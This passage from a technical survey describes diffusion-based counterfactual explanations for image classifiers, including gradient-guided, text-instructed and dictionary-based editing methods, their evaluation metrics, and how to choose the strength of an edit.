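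The other result is more informative. When they explained the robust model with the target class "Granny Smith", the apple variety, the edits added written text, presumably because some training photographs contained text. The edits for two ordinary classifiers added no text even though the same robust model was helping, so at least here, a strong feature of the helper did not carry over into the explanation. But this is only one class and a few pictures, so Farid and colleagues still seem mostly right to object that a visible feature in a DVCE image is weak evidence about the classifier unless it disappears when the helper runs alone.

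### Latent diffusion with a filter

LDCE (Farid et al., 2023) is a latent diffusion method designed to work without a helper model and to run faster. At each step, it estimates the noise-free latent code, decodes it into an image, runs the classifier on that image and sends the gradient back through the decoder.

To remove adversarial static, LDCE checks the classifier's gradient against the diffusion model's own predictions. Many diffusion models can predict the noise both with a description, such as "a photo of a bulbul", and without one. By Bayes' rule again, the difference between the two predictions indicates which changes would make the image fit the description better. At each position in the code, LDCE sets the classifier's gradient to zero if it differs from this direction by more than a set angle, which was between 45° and 55° in the paper's experiments.

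What the diffusion model has learned about bulbuls can therefore block a change but cannot add one, which answers part of the objection to DVCE. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the filter lowered the FID from 21.7 to 14.0, but it also lowered the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%. Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial. Others may have depended on features that the classifier really uses but the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class. For example, if a classifier recognises bulbuls by a photographer's caption, the filter may well remove the caption from the explanation.

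LDCE took 156 seconds for four images, while DVCE took 210. LDCE can use a general-purpose image generator, so it doesn't need a model trained on the classifier's own data, and the same approach worked for flowers and pets. Farid and colleagues warn that such generators may do poorly on specialised images such as medical scans. They also found blurry images and distorted faces and bodies.

### Newer methods

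DiME, DVCE and LDCE now serve mainly as baselines. *MaskDiME* (February 2026) keeps DiME's guidance but runs in a single pass and limits each change to a region that it updates along the way. Zeng and colleagues developed the two fastest successors and compare their methods with it.

FiRe (August 2026) keeps the noise at one intermediate level, a mixture of 60% photograph and 40% noise, instead of reducing it gradually. At high noise levels, an edit can change the picture a lot but tends to spread into hair and background, while at low levels it stays in place but may be too weak to flip the decision. A network trained to turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single step produces a picture for the classifier. This picture is sharper than the one Tweedie's formula gives, and producing it doesn't require DiME's inner loop. The classifier's gradient then changes the noisy image, and the cycle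 repeats up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 85% to prevent needless changes.

FiRe made 1,000 edited images in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. However, it needs a new generator for each dataset, and training one took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four graphics processors.

CLEAR (October 2026) works in an autoencoder's code and needs no training, because it uses generators that others have released. Its generator produces a velocity v at each step, the direction in which the code should move to become a natural picture. The classifier contributes a push u. If the angle between them is more than 90°, the two conflict, and Zeng and colleagues split the push into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it:

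u_new = u_perpendicular + (1 − β) · u_along, with β = −cos(angle) / 0.5, at most 1

CLEAR keeps the perpendicular part unchanged. It shrinks the opposing part by about half at an angle of 105° and removes it entirely from 120° on. It also caps the adjusted push at the length of v. This is a compromise between adding the full push, which can distort the picture, and removing everything that opposes the generator, which can leave the edit too weak. CLEAR ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME.

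The table gives Zeng and colleagues' results for a smile classifier on larger celebrity portraits. FID is biased towards edits that barely change the picture. Split FID (sFID) reduces this bias by comparing the edited versions of one half of the photographs with the originals of the other half.

| Method | Year | FID | Split FID | Flip rate | Facial attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 2022 | 18.1 | 27.7 | 97.0% | 2.63 |
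| LDCE | 2023 | 13.6 | 25.8 | not reported | 2.44 |
| MaskDiME | 2026 | 2.5 | 18.1 | 99.4% | 1.41 |
| FiRe | 2026 | 2.0 | 17.9 | 99.9% | 1.22 |
| CLEAR | 2026 | 2.2 | 17.4 | 99.6% | 1.30 |

Progress since 2023 looks much smaller by split FID than by ordinary FID. The newest methods restore the original pixels outside a region, which lowers FID whether or not the edit itself looks better. Zeng and colleagues' tests of FiRe's components show the same effect. Holding the noise level fixed lowered FID from 31.5 to 19.1, and adding FiRe's masks then lowered it to 4.0, so the masks seem to matter more by that measure. Fixing the noise level lowered split FID more than adding the masks did, from 42.2 to 30.2 compared with 30.2 to 24.3.

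The last column is also ambiguous. A separate network counts how many attributes, such as age or make-up, change along with the smile. Fewer changes are usually better, but if the smile classifier also relies on make-up, a faithful explanation should change both. Farid and colleagues point out that the editing method then scores worse because of a correlation that the classifier learned.

### Named concepts and blocked edits

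C-VCE, the 2026 method of Oueslati and colleagues, avoids running a classifier on noisy images by building one into the denoiser. The middle of the denoising network computes a list of probabilities for named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the network uses this list to predict the noise. To add a smile, the user sets that entry to 1. The method then exaggerates the difference this makes:

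n̂ = (1 + w) · n̂_edited − w · n̂_unedited

The predictions are those with and without the user's change, and w = 3 worked best.

Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a latent version of DVCE, whose edits sometimes gave people glowing teeth and plastic-looking skin. C-VCE's smiles looked more natural, and its average pixel change was 31% smaller. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's edited pictures and 3.8% of latent DVCE's. C-VCE flipped the decision slightly less often, at 97.9% against 99.8%. It requires training a diffusion model on images with concept labels, sampling is slow, and it has only been tested on celebrity faces so far.

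C-VCE uses an outside classifier to help locate the region to edit and to count the flips, but the classifier's gradient doesn't determine what C-VCE draws there. The smile in the edited picture is therefore the generator's version of a smile. If the classifier's decision flips, the user learns that it responds to this version. This is closer to testing a feature than to searching for whatever the classifier uses.

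The generator also limits which edits are possible. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to pictures of women, C-VCE flipped the beard classifier in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the latent version of DVCE. The training data contains few bearded women, so the generator suppressed the beard. When they changed "female" to "male", the generator kept long hair, which some men in the data have, but removed make-up.

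They regard this as an advantage because it keeps the edits plausible, but it can be a serious drawback when the goal is to explain a classifier. For example, a developer might want to know whether a classifier meant to detect beards is responding to the person's sex instead. Pictures of bearded women would help distinguish the two, but C-VCE rarely produces them. A strong image prior (what the generator has learned about which pictures are likely) can hide a classifier's mistake as well as add a feature of its own.

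Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, deliberately block some changes. They run an adversarial attack through a diffusion denoiser, which filters out the adversarial noise, and penalise changes to features that correlate with the label without causing it. They accept that the classifier may use such features but argue that changing them rarely gives a meaningful or actionable explanation. That may be true for someone who wants advice on how to get a different decision, but not for a developer looking for the classifier's mistakes.

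Augustin and colleagues used a diffusion model trained without class labels as the image prior, so all features specific to the target class have to come from a classifier. This makes the prior more neutral about the classes, but it still learns which features occur together. If its training images rarely show a beard without a male face, editing an image towards "beard" may change the face as well.

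A better approach is to test the suspected feature on real photographs. Farid and colleagues took pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified and edited them until it gave the correct label. For young bald eagles, the edits added the white head that only adults have. They also collected 50 ordinary photographs for each suspected weakness. The network misclassified 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the painted wooden spoons, which it tended to mistake for maracas, and 48% of the closed-toe sandals. Retraining its last layer on half of these photographs reduced the errors on the other half. No generator produced these photographs, so the weaknesses are real. But they don't prove that the missing white head causes the eagle errors, because young eagles also lack the adults' white tail.

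## How are counterfactuals made from written instructions, without access to the classifier's internals?

Computing a classifier's gradient requires its weights, which users don't have if a company offers the classifier only as an online service that takes a picture and returns a label. Users can still describe a change in words, have a text-guided image generator make it, and compare the classifier's labels for the original and edited pictures.

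In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) started with a photograph of a boy and a strapped-in teddy bear in the back of a car. A ResNet-50 labeled the photograph "seat belt". They changed "car" to "bus" in the caption and had Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, redraw the photograph to match.

The first step is to invert the photograph, which for a diffusion model means finding a noisy code that the model denoises back into the same picture. Much of the edit's quality depends on this inversion.

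### Inverting a photograph

The usual starting point is DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a way of sampling that adds no fresh noise along the way, so that each starting code leads to exactly one picture. Let z_t be the code at noise level t, and let r_t = √((1 − a_t)/a_t) be the ratio of noise to picture at that level, with a_t as in the mixing formula for diffusion models. For the rescaled code u_t = z_t/√a_t, a denoising step subtracts some of the predicted noise n̂:

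u_{t−1} = u_t − (r_t − r_{t−1}) · n̂(z_t)

DDIM inversion goes the other way, from the photograph to noise:

u_{t+1} = u_t + (r_{t+1} − r_t) · n̂(z_t)

An exact reversal would use the prediction n̂(z_{t+1}), but z_{t+1} is unknown until the step is complete. The method instead uses the prediction for the current code, on the assumption that the two predictions are nearly equal. *FreeInv* (2025) explains that the mismatch between them determines the reconstruction error.

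The error is small until text guidance comes in. Diffusion models tend to follow a prompt too loosely, so the sampler exaggerates the prompt's effect:

n̂ = n̂(no text) + w · (n̂(text) − n̂(no text))

This is called classifier-free guidance because it steers the picture without any classifier's gradient. Stable Diffusion's default is w = 7.5. The difference in brackets varies from step to step, so multiplying it by 7.5 also magnifies the mismatch, and the errors add up. *EDICT* (Wallace, Gokul and Naik, 2022) measured this on 5,000 photographs with pixel values from −1 to 1. The mean squared error of the reconstruction was 0.030 without text and 0.420 with full guidance. The latter means a typical error of about a third of the range from black to white. Taking 200 steps instead of 50 reduced the error without text to 0.023 but raised the error with full guidance to 0.497.

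Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, correct the drift by tuning the empty prompt. They first run DDIM inversion with w = 1 and save every code along the way, z*₀ to z*_T. Then they start from the noisiest code and denoise with w = 7.5. At each step, gradient descent adjusts ∅_t, the vector that stands for the empty prompt, to minimise

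‖z*_{t−1} − z_{t−1}(z_t, ∅_t, text)‖²

so that the next code lands close to the saved one. The following step continues from the code actually reached, and can therefore correct some of the remaining error.

Tuning the empty prompt works well because its prediction has a weight of 1 − 7.5 = −6.5 in the guidance formula, so small adjustments have large effects. The caption stays unchanged, and its words can still be edited. When Mokady and colleagues tuned the caption's vectors instead, the reconstruction was about as good, but the photograph became harder to edit because the vectors for a few words now encoded much of its visual detail.

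Null-text inversion takes about a minute per photograph on a data-centre graphics processor. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) skips this tuning and uses the caption in place of the empty prompt, because the tuned vector ends up close to the caption's own vector. The difference in brackets is then zero during reconstruction, so there is nothing to magnify. The published version, *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025), reports visually equivalent reconstructions more than 30 times as fast.

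EDICT makes the inversion exact. It keeps two copies of the code and updates each with the noise predicted from the other, so the prediction needed to undo a step is always available. This doubles the computation and lowers the error to 0.015. The autoencoder alone produces the same error, so even a perfect inversion returns a slightly altered photograph.

### Changing one word of the caption

Changing a single word in the prompt can change the whole image even when the noise stays the same, so an accurate inversion isn't enough. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022), changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" produced a cake of a different shape.

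They traced the layout to the network's cross-attention, the part that connects the picture to the words. For each position in the picture, the network computes a weight for every word:

M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Here Q comes from the picture, K comes from the words, and d is the dimension of the vectors. The network mixes a second set of word vectors, V, in the proportions given by M to get MV. The weights for "bear" are largest in the part of the picture that shows the bear.

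Prompt-to-prompt editing generates one image from the old caption and one from the new caption, starting from the same noise. At each step, it copies the attention weights M from the old run into the new one but keeps the new caption's values V. If the edit changes "car" to "bus", the word "bus" then affects the same parts of the image that "car" did.

The early steps settle the composition, so the user can copy the weights for only some of the steps. Without any copying, the composition is lost, but if the weights are copied at every step, the new object has to fit the old outline. When Hertz and colleagues tried to turn a bicycle into a car by copying at every step, it remained a bicycle. The weights are also coarse, which limits how precisely the user can place an edit. In the cake example, lemons in the background turned into pumpkins too.

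Prabhu and colleagues combined this technique with null-text inversion to put the boy in a bus. ResNet-50's probability for "seat belt" fell from 97% to 52%. The same word swap lowered it from 96% to 20% in a photograph of a woman, and from 57% to 20% in one of a boy in sunglasses. Another class, "sunglass", overtook "seat belt" only in the sunglasses photograph, so a flip rate would have missed the other two effects. The average change for this swap was 31 percentage points.

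The network may treat a car interior as evidence for a seat belt, since people photograph seat belts mostly in cars. But Prabhu and colleagues describe the change of vehicle as barely perceptible. If a viewer can hardly tell that the boy is in a bus, the network may be responding to something else, such as a belt that the editor redrew less clearly. For the woman, the classes that gained included "hair spray" and "crossword puzzle", which suggests that the picture was unfamiliar to the network rather than recognisable as a bus. Changing the car into a different car, or testing photographs of seat belts in real buses, would help to separate the two explanations.

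### Editors that follow instructions

Newer editors take a photograph and an instruction, such as "change the car interior to a bus interior", and need neither a caption nor an inversion. Developers train them on sets of an instruction, a source image and an edited image (Chow, Li and colleagues, *EditMGT*, 2025). *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes a model that receives the original image and the instruction as one sequence, so it can use the original while generating the edit. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) compares editors including Google's Nano Banana 2, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 and versions of FLUX.2 from Black Forest Labs.

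Written instructions make feature tests cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used Qwen-Image-3.0 for 5,079 small edits, of which 87% succeeded, at about 0.13 yuan per attempt. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) recommends that each instruction change only one concept and name both what should change and what must not. For the image of the boy, the instruction could include "keep the boy, the teddy bear, the belt and the lighting exactly as they are".

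The editor may not follow the instruction exactly. Chow and colleagues point out that a diffusion model recomputes the entire picture, and that good training data can't guarantee that the parts outside the intended edit stay the same. In *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), maps of the pixel differences show that Qwen-Image-Edit altered a fox and a woman's appearance when the instructions were about other things. One remedy compared in the paper reduced such changes but made the editor follow instructions less well. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) found that for a few prompts Qwen-Image-Edit regenerated the scene instead of editing it.

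Editors differ in this respect, but their ranking depends on the measure. In a comparison by Chow and colleagues, null-text inversion did better than InstructPix2Pix, an early instruction editor, on pixel difference (0.075 against 0.121) but worse on the similarity of features extracted by a vision network (0.68 against 0.76). For *MIEScore* (2026), people rated 12 editors on tasks that combine several source pictures and found GPT-Image-2, Nano-Banana-Pro and Wan2.7-Image the most reliable at preserving attributes.

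*When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) has a language model score unrelated changes from 0 to 10 and also compares image structure outside the edited region. But a classifier may react to changes that the language model misses and that barely affect an average over the image. Some researchers therefore check every edit separately, as in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which requires enough change inside the intended region and little outside it.

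### Learning words for the classifier's classes

So far the user has had to choose the edit. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, proposes TIME, a method that instead derives the edit from the classifier's predictions. TIME teaches Stable Diffusion new words for what the classifier's classes look like.

The first new word represents the context, which is what all pictures in the dataset have in common, such as a centred face. TIME gives the model training pictures with added noise and the prompt "A [context] picture", then adjusts the new word's vector, but not the model's weights, until the model predicts the noise as well as possible. It then learns a word for each class in the same way, using the prompt "A [context] image with a [class]" and only the pictures that the classifier assigned to that class. TIME uses the classifier only to label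 the training pictures and to check the finished edit.

To explain a decision, TIME inverts the photograph with EDICT using the prompt for the predicted class, stops partway to noise, and denoises with the prompt for the target class. At first many photographs barely changed, so Jeanneret and colleagues replaced the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the prompt for the original class:

n̂ = (1 + w) · n̂(target prompt) − w · n̂(original prompt)

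This pushes the picture away from the original class as well as towards the target. In a test on 1,000 faces, it raised the flip rate for a smile classifier from 75.9% to 92.9%. The context word helped about as much; without it, the flip rate was 73.9%. If an edit fails to flip the decision, TIME tries again with more noise or stronger guidance.

On the full test set, TIME flipped the smile classifier's output for 97.1% of faces and an age classifier's for 89.9%. DiME, which uses the classifier's gradient, reached 97.0% on both. TIME took 45 seconds per edit and DiME took 163. But TIME's age edits changed an average of 4.2 facial attributes, compared with 2.1 for DiME's.

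That difference points to a weakness in the method, because a class word captures whatever is common in the pictures the classifier put in that class, whether or not the classifier uses it. If the people it classifies as old often wear glasses, the word for "old" may include glasses even if they have no effect on the score. Because a good classifier's predictions mostly match the true labels, the word may also describe real old people more than the features the classifier uses. When an edit made with the word flips the prediction, we know that something the word captures affects the classifier, but we don't know which part.

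The problem is worse in driving scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should stop or move on. TIME flipped 81.8% of the classifier's decisions but changed most of each scene. Jeanneret and colleagues point out that red lights disappeared and motion blur appeared when the label changed from "stop" to "move". These are reasonable hypotheses about what the classifier uses, but they would need separate tests because so much else changed. TIME's new words are lists of numbers that nobody can read, so viewers still have to interpret the edited images themselves.

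### A minimum-cost list of edits

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) makes each step readable. It uses lists of the objects in each picture, taken from the dataset's annotations. For a picture that the classifier labels "stop", it finds the picture labeled "move" whose list it can reach with the smallest total change by adding, removing and replacing objects.

Each edit is measured by a distance in WordNet's hierarchy of words. For replacing one object with another, this is the length of the shortest path between the two words. For adding or removing an object, it is the distance from the object's word to the top of the hierarchy. Suppose the "stop" picture contains a car, a person and a tree, and the "move" picture contains a truck and a tree. The tree stays, the car is replaced with a truck, which is a short distance away, and the person is removed. An optimal matching algorithm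 finds the set of edits with the smallest total distance, and the user can rule out an impossible edit by setting its distance to infinity.

The method then applies the edits one at a time and runs the classifier after each, because some of them may be enough to change the prediction. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, can choose each next edit based on the current picture. Alternatively, the method can start with the edits that come up most often across the class, or rank the picture's own edits by how often they come up. For each edit, a detector and a segmentation model mark the region, and Stable Diffusion inpaints it.

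Spanos and colleagues write that applying the complete set of edits guarantees a change of class, but it guarantees only that the edited picture's list of objects matches that of a real picture with the target label. The two pictures still differ in lighting and in the positions and sizes of objects, so the classifier may label them differently. The study's flip rates, all below 100%, confirm this.

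They tested the method on driving scenes with four ordinary image classifiers and several versions of Claude, Anthropic's vision-language model, from 2024 and early 2025. They also showed 31 people the edit sequences and asked them at which step the label should change to "move" and whether the picture was free of severe flaws. The flip rates in the table cover the three orderings, and the other columns come from the survey.

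| Classifier | Type | Flip rate | Edits until the classifier flipped | Edits until people would | Pictures without severe flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | convolutional | 85–89% | 5.2 | 2.2 | 60% |
| ConvNeXt | convolutional | 81–95% | 7.4 | 2.3 | 34% |
| EfficientNet | convolutional | 88–98% | 6.0 | 2.7 | 30% |
| Swin | transformer | 83–94% | 6.3 | 2.3 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | vision-language | 95–96% | 2.9 | 1.9 | 70% |
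| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | vision-language | 97–98% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | vision-language | 99–100% | 2.5 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | vision-language | 96–98% | 4.3 | 2.7 | 70% |

In one scene, the first edit removed a car that blocked the road. People would have changed the label at that point, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. DenseNet changed it only after six edits. By then, a pavement and a building had also disappeared, and a halo had appeared.

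Spanos and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models understand these scenes in terms similar to people's and that the convolutional and transformer classifiers don't. The late flips are consistent with this but could have other explanations. Each round of inpainting adds artifacts, which may have changed DenseNet's output. The first edit may have failed to change it because the inpainting left traces of the car. Claude's prompt also included the rule that the label depends on whether the surroundings require the car to stop, while DenseNet had only its training examples to learn from.

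Their second experiment is also evidence against a general claim about convolutional networks. On everyday scenes such as bedrooms, a convolutional ResNet-18 changed its prediction after an average of 2.5 edits, and two Claude models did so after 2.1 to 3.0. So the gap on driving scenes may be due more to those particular classifiers, or to the difficulty of erasing large cars, than to the type of network.

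The lists of edits are useful in themselves. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common edits for changing the output from "stop" to "move" removed cars, poles, streetlights and people. For the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, they also removed vegetation, so a developer could test whether vegetation affects its decisions.

### Comparison with gradient methods

A written instruction specifies the change being tested, so even an unchanged score is informative, provided the editor made the change. A gradient search has no comparable negative result because it continues until an edit changes the classifier's output. Editing without the gradient also makes it less likely that an edit exploits the classifier's weak spots. This protection is weaker when a method tries many edits and stops at the first one that flips the classification, as TIME and V-CECE do, because that edit may have succeeded through an artifact.

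A written edit can test only what someone thought to write. Prabhu and colleagues widened the range of edits by having a language model propose changes to their captions, but they note that this still misses changes that are hard to put into words. A faint texture left by one hospital's scanner might be hard to describe, for example. V-CECE's object annotations limit it further. It can remove a traffic light, but it can't turn the light from red to green unless the annotations list red and green lights separately.

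A gradient search doesn't need such a list, because it can raise a score through any feature the generator can draw, and a person can try to name the result afterward. C-VCE, the method of Oueslati and colleagues, lies between the two approaches, because the user names the concept and a gradient-based mask limits where the picture changes. A developer with the weights can also use both approaches in turn. For example, a gradient search produced the edits that gave young bald eagles a white head, and the developer can then use the instruction "give this eagle a white head" to test any classifier, including one whose weights are secret.

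## How large should an edit be?

An instruction such as "give this eagle a white head" doesn't specify how white the head should become or how freely the editor may redraw the rest of the bird. If the edit is too small, its effect on the classifier's score can't be distinguished from random differences between runs of the editor. If it is too large, the background, the pose and the texture of the feathers change as well, and all of these changes affect the score. A gradient search can stop once the classifier is confident enough in the target class, as FiRe does, but in a feature test someone has to choose the size of the edit.

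### Two kinds of noise

"Noise" has two meanings here. Injected noise is the random noise that a diffusion editor adds to the image, and adding more of it lets the result move further from the original. Measurement noise is stray variation in the classifier's score that hides the effect being measured.

Some of the variation in the scores comes from the noise injected during editing. Two runs with the same photograph and instruction start from different random numbers, so they produce slightly different pictures and scores. Using the same random numbers for every edit in a comparison removes this variation, but the result then holds only for that set of numbers. Repeating the comparison with several sets shows how much the score varies.

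Edit artifacts are harder to deal with than random variation because they can shift the score in the same direction in every run. Averaging over many runs reduces the random variation but not this shift.

### The settings that control edit strength

Editors have different settings for edit strength, and some have several. Raising the distance penalty or the share of steps with reused attention weakens the edit, while raising any of the other settings strengthens it.

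| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise level | The original detail survives and the feature hardly changes | The editor redraws the layout, the background or the subject |
| Guidance scale | The picture follows the instruction only weakly | Other features change too, and the picture may look unnatural |
| Distance penalty | The picture drifts away from the original | The change is too faint to see |
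| Share of steps with reused attention | The composition changes along with the object | The new object has to fit the old outline |
| Latent step size | The decoded picture barely changes | The decoded picture is no longer realistic |

The usual way to set the starting noise comes from an editor called SDEdit. The user picks a fraction r between 0 and 1, and denoising starts from that point on the noise scale instead of from pure noise (*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, 2025). *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026) describes the tradeoff: starting from more noise gives the editor more freedom to change the image but makes the result less faithful to the original. The region-constrained method that edited only the jay's head has a related setting, trajectory truncation.

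Augustin and colleagues tried starting DVCE at 25%, 50% and 75% of the noise scale and chose 50% as the best compromise between closeness to the original image, realism and visible features of the target class. The classifier's confidence would have been a poor guide to this choice because it was at least 90% at every setting in three of their four examples. In the fourth, a Siamese cat edited towards "Egyptian cat", it was 76% at the lowest noise level.

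The guidance scale has a side effect that Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, call attribute amplification. Their diffusion model receives a list of attributes, and the user changes one entry. Suppose the list contains sex, age and smiling, and the user changes the sex. Guidance exaggerates the effect of the whole list, so a higher scale may also make a young face younger and a slight smile broader. Their remedy gives each group of attributes its own weight:

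n̂ = n̂(no attributes) + Σ w_g · (n̂(group g) − n̂(no attributes))

Here n̂ is the predicted noise and w_g is the weight of group g. The attribute under test can then have a high weight and the others a low one. This requires a model trained with labelled attributes. The formula doesn't determine which attributes the edit should leave alone, so someone must decide, for example, whether a person's hair should turn grey when the edit makes them older.

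For the distance penalty, the difficulty is that one weight can have very different effects on different photographs. Augustin and colleagues tested an earlier method, Blended Diffusion, with penalty weights of 100, 500 and 1,000. For a photograph of a weasel, the classifier's confidence in "guinea pig" fell from 86% to 12% and then 5%. For a lynx, the confidence in "cheetah" fell from 67% to 38% and then rose to 77%. DVCE avoids much of this by scaling both gradients to length 1 before weighting them. Apart from a common factor, each step is

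0.1 · g/‖g‖ − 0.15 · d/‖d‖

where g is the classifier's gradient after the cone projection and d is the gradient of the distance to the original. These weights worked across photographs and classifiers without further tuning.

An editor's strength setting also doesn't measure the size of the change. *Diffusion Editing with Soft Mask* (2026) tested strength settings from 0 to 1. With a simple baseline, naive mixing, a score for how well the picture matches the new prompt stayed near its original value of 29.0 until the setting passed 0.8, then rose to 35.4 at 1. Someone who tested only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would have concluded that the editor did nothing.

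*FlowSlider* (2026) adds that the noise level and the guidance scale often alter what an edit changes as well as how much, so a higher setting may weaken the intended feature. It splits each update into a part that preserves the original and a part that steers towards the new description, and scales only the steering part. Comparing two editors at their default settings can mislead for the same reason. *Semantic Editing with Coupled Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) runs each editor at several settings and plots how closely the results match the prompt against their distance from the original, so that editors can be compared at equal distance.

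### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that at edit strength s the intended feature raises the classifier's score by 0.10s. Artifacts raise it by another 0.02s², and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.08. The tester wants to know the feature's effect and can't see the artifacts' share, so both the artifacts and the random variation count as error. The typical size of the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ratio of effect to error is

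0.10s / √(0.08² + (0.02s²)²)

| Edit strength s | Effect of the feature | Effect of artifacts | Ratio of effect to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

An edit of intermediate strength works best. The ratio of the effect being measured to the typical error peaks at s = √(0.08/0.02) = 2, where artifacts and random variation contribute equally to the error. Random variation contributes more at lower strengths, and artifacts contribute more at higher ones. Even at the peak, the effect is less than twice the typical error, so a single edited image would be weak evidence.

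Averaging over more runs reduces the random variation but not the artifacts, so at s = 2 the ratio cannot exceed 0.20/0.08 = 2.5. Averaging and also making the edit smaller works better. With 16 runs, the random variation falls to 0.08/√16 = 0.02, the best strength falls to 1, and the ratio rises to 3.5.

The example rests on several assumptions, each of which can fail:

- **The feature's effect grows in a straight line.** A probability can't rise above 1, so the effect must level off eventually. Some classifiers respond to a feature only past a threshold, and then a small edit shows nothing however often one repeats it.
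- **Artifacts grow faster than the feature's effect.** If they grew as 0.02s instead, the ratio would keep rising towards 5 and the largest edit would be best.
- **There are no artifacts at strength zero.** Most editors alter the picture a little even when nobody asks for a change. A reconstruction control, which compares the edited image with the reconstruction, removes much of this.
- **The random variation stays the same.** It may well grow when a stronger edit means more injected noise, which would favour smaller edits.
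- **The two effects simply add up.** Real classifiers aren't linear, so they may not.

The value s = 2 applies only to this example. More generally, when artifacts grow faster than the intended effect, the best edit strength is intermediate and depends on how many runs are feasible.

DVCE's comparison with two earlier methods loosely fits this pattern. The earlier methods changed the pixels by totals of 5,139 and 35,678, while DVCE changed them by 12,799 and had the best FID. But the three methods differ in much more than edit size, and a good FID doesn't mean that an edit reveals what the classifier uses.

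### DiDAE: letting the data set the step

DiDAE (disentangled diffusion autoencoder) extends Bender and Morik's method, which splits an image's representation into components and changes one at a time. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed step with one taken from the data.

A large pretrained network, whose weights stay fixed, first encodes the photograph as a vector z. A dictionary supplies directions in the space of such vectors, for example one for blond hair, and a coefficient c for each direction records how strongly the photograph shows it. The edit moves the vector along a single direction v:

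z' = z + (c' − c) · v

A diffusion model then generates the image for z'. It starts from an inversion of the photograph, which helps preserve the pose and layout.

One way to choose the new coefficient c' is to use a fixed step size l, which gives c' = (1 − l) · c, so l = 1 removes the component and l = 2 reverses it. But the change is then proportional to the original coefficient. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the blond-hair coefficient runs from −3 to 4 in real photographs. With l = 2, a portrait with a coefficient of 0.5 moves to −0.5, while one with a coefficient of 3 moves to −3. With l = 5, they move to −2 and −12, and −12 is far outside the range of real photographs.

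DiDAE instead records the lowest and highest value of each coefficient in a set of validation images and moves the coefficient to one of these two limits. Bender and colleagues call the range between them a trust region. In the example, the coefficient would move to −3 for both portraits, which corresponds to l = 7 for one and l = 2 for the other.

In a comparison on celebrity portraits, fixed steps of 1 or less barely changed the image and steps of 5 or more made the faces unrealistic, while the trust region avoided both problems. The evidence is a set of example pictures from one dataset, and it doesn't identify the best step between 1 and 5. The step that produces the best picture also may not be the best one for measuring a classifier's response.

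The trust region keeps one coefficient within its usual range but doesn't limit how that coefficient combines with the others, so an edit can still produce a mixture of features that no photograph shows. And because the limits are the minimum and maximum of a sample, a single odd image can set them.

Going to the limit is a deliberate departure from the search for the smallest change. DiDAE can estimate the smallest step that would flip the decision. It approximates the classifier by a linear function of the vector, P(z) = w·z + b, which reaches zero after a step of

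δ = −P(z) / (w·v)

along the direction v. Bender and colleagues use this number only to predict whether an edit will flip the decision. They don't use it to set the size, because they want a clear change in one factor and not a faint one in many. Their results suggest that stopping at the predicted border would also be unreliable. For a classifier that tells fireboats from lifeboats, the approximation predicted 444 flips from editing the water jet, but only 109 of the finished pictures flipped the real classifier.

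An edit can fail to flip a classifier's decision because it leaves a relevant feature unchanged, even if the edit isn't too small. In one experiment, the classifier had learned "blond" from portraits in which hair colour and sex almost always went together, and it relied on both. DiDAE darkened the hair without changing the person's sex, so the two features conflicted, and 53% of attempts flipped the decision. Darkening the hair further would not remove that conflict.

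On ImageNet photographs, the edits were often larger than intended. Edits meant to add or remove rail tracks for a freight-car classifier often rearranged the whole scene. Bender and colleagues suspect that faces vary smoothly while photographs of trains fall into separate groups, so the decoder has to jump between groups, but they haven't tested this. They judge DiDAE mainly by Gain, a measure of whether its pictures help repair a classifier. Gain doesn't show what step size is best for a feature test.

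### Varying an edit gradually

A tester can use many edit strengths instead of choosing one, and plot the classifier's output against them. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, did this with an instruction editor. They gave it a photograph of a light-furred dog and the instruction "change the fur color to black", then raised the guidance scale from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, producing 92 images.

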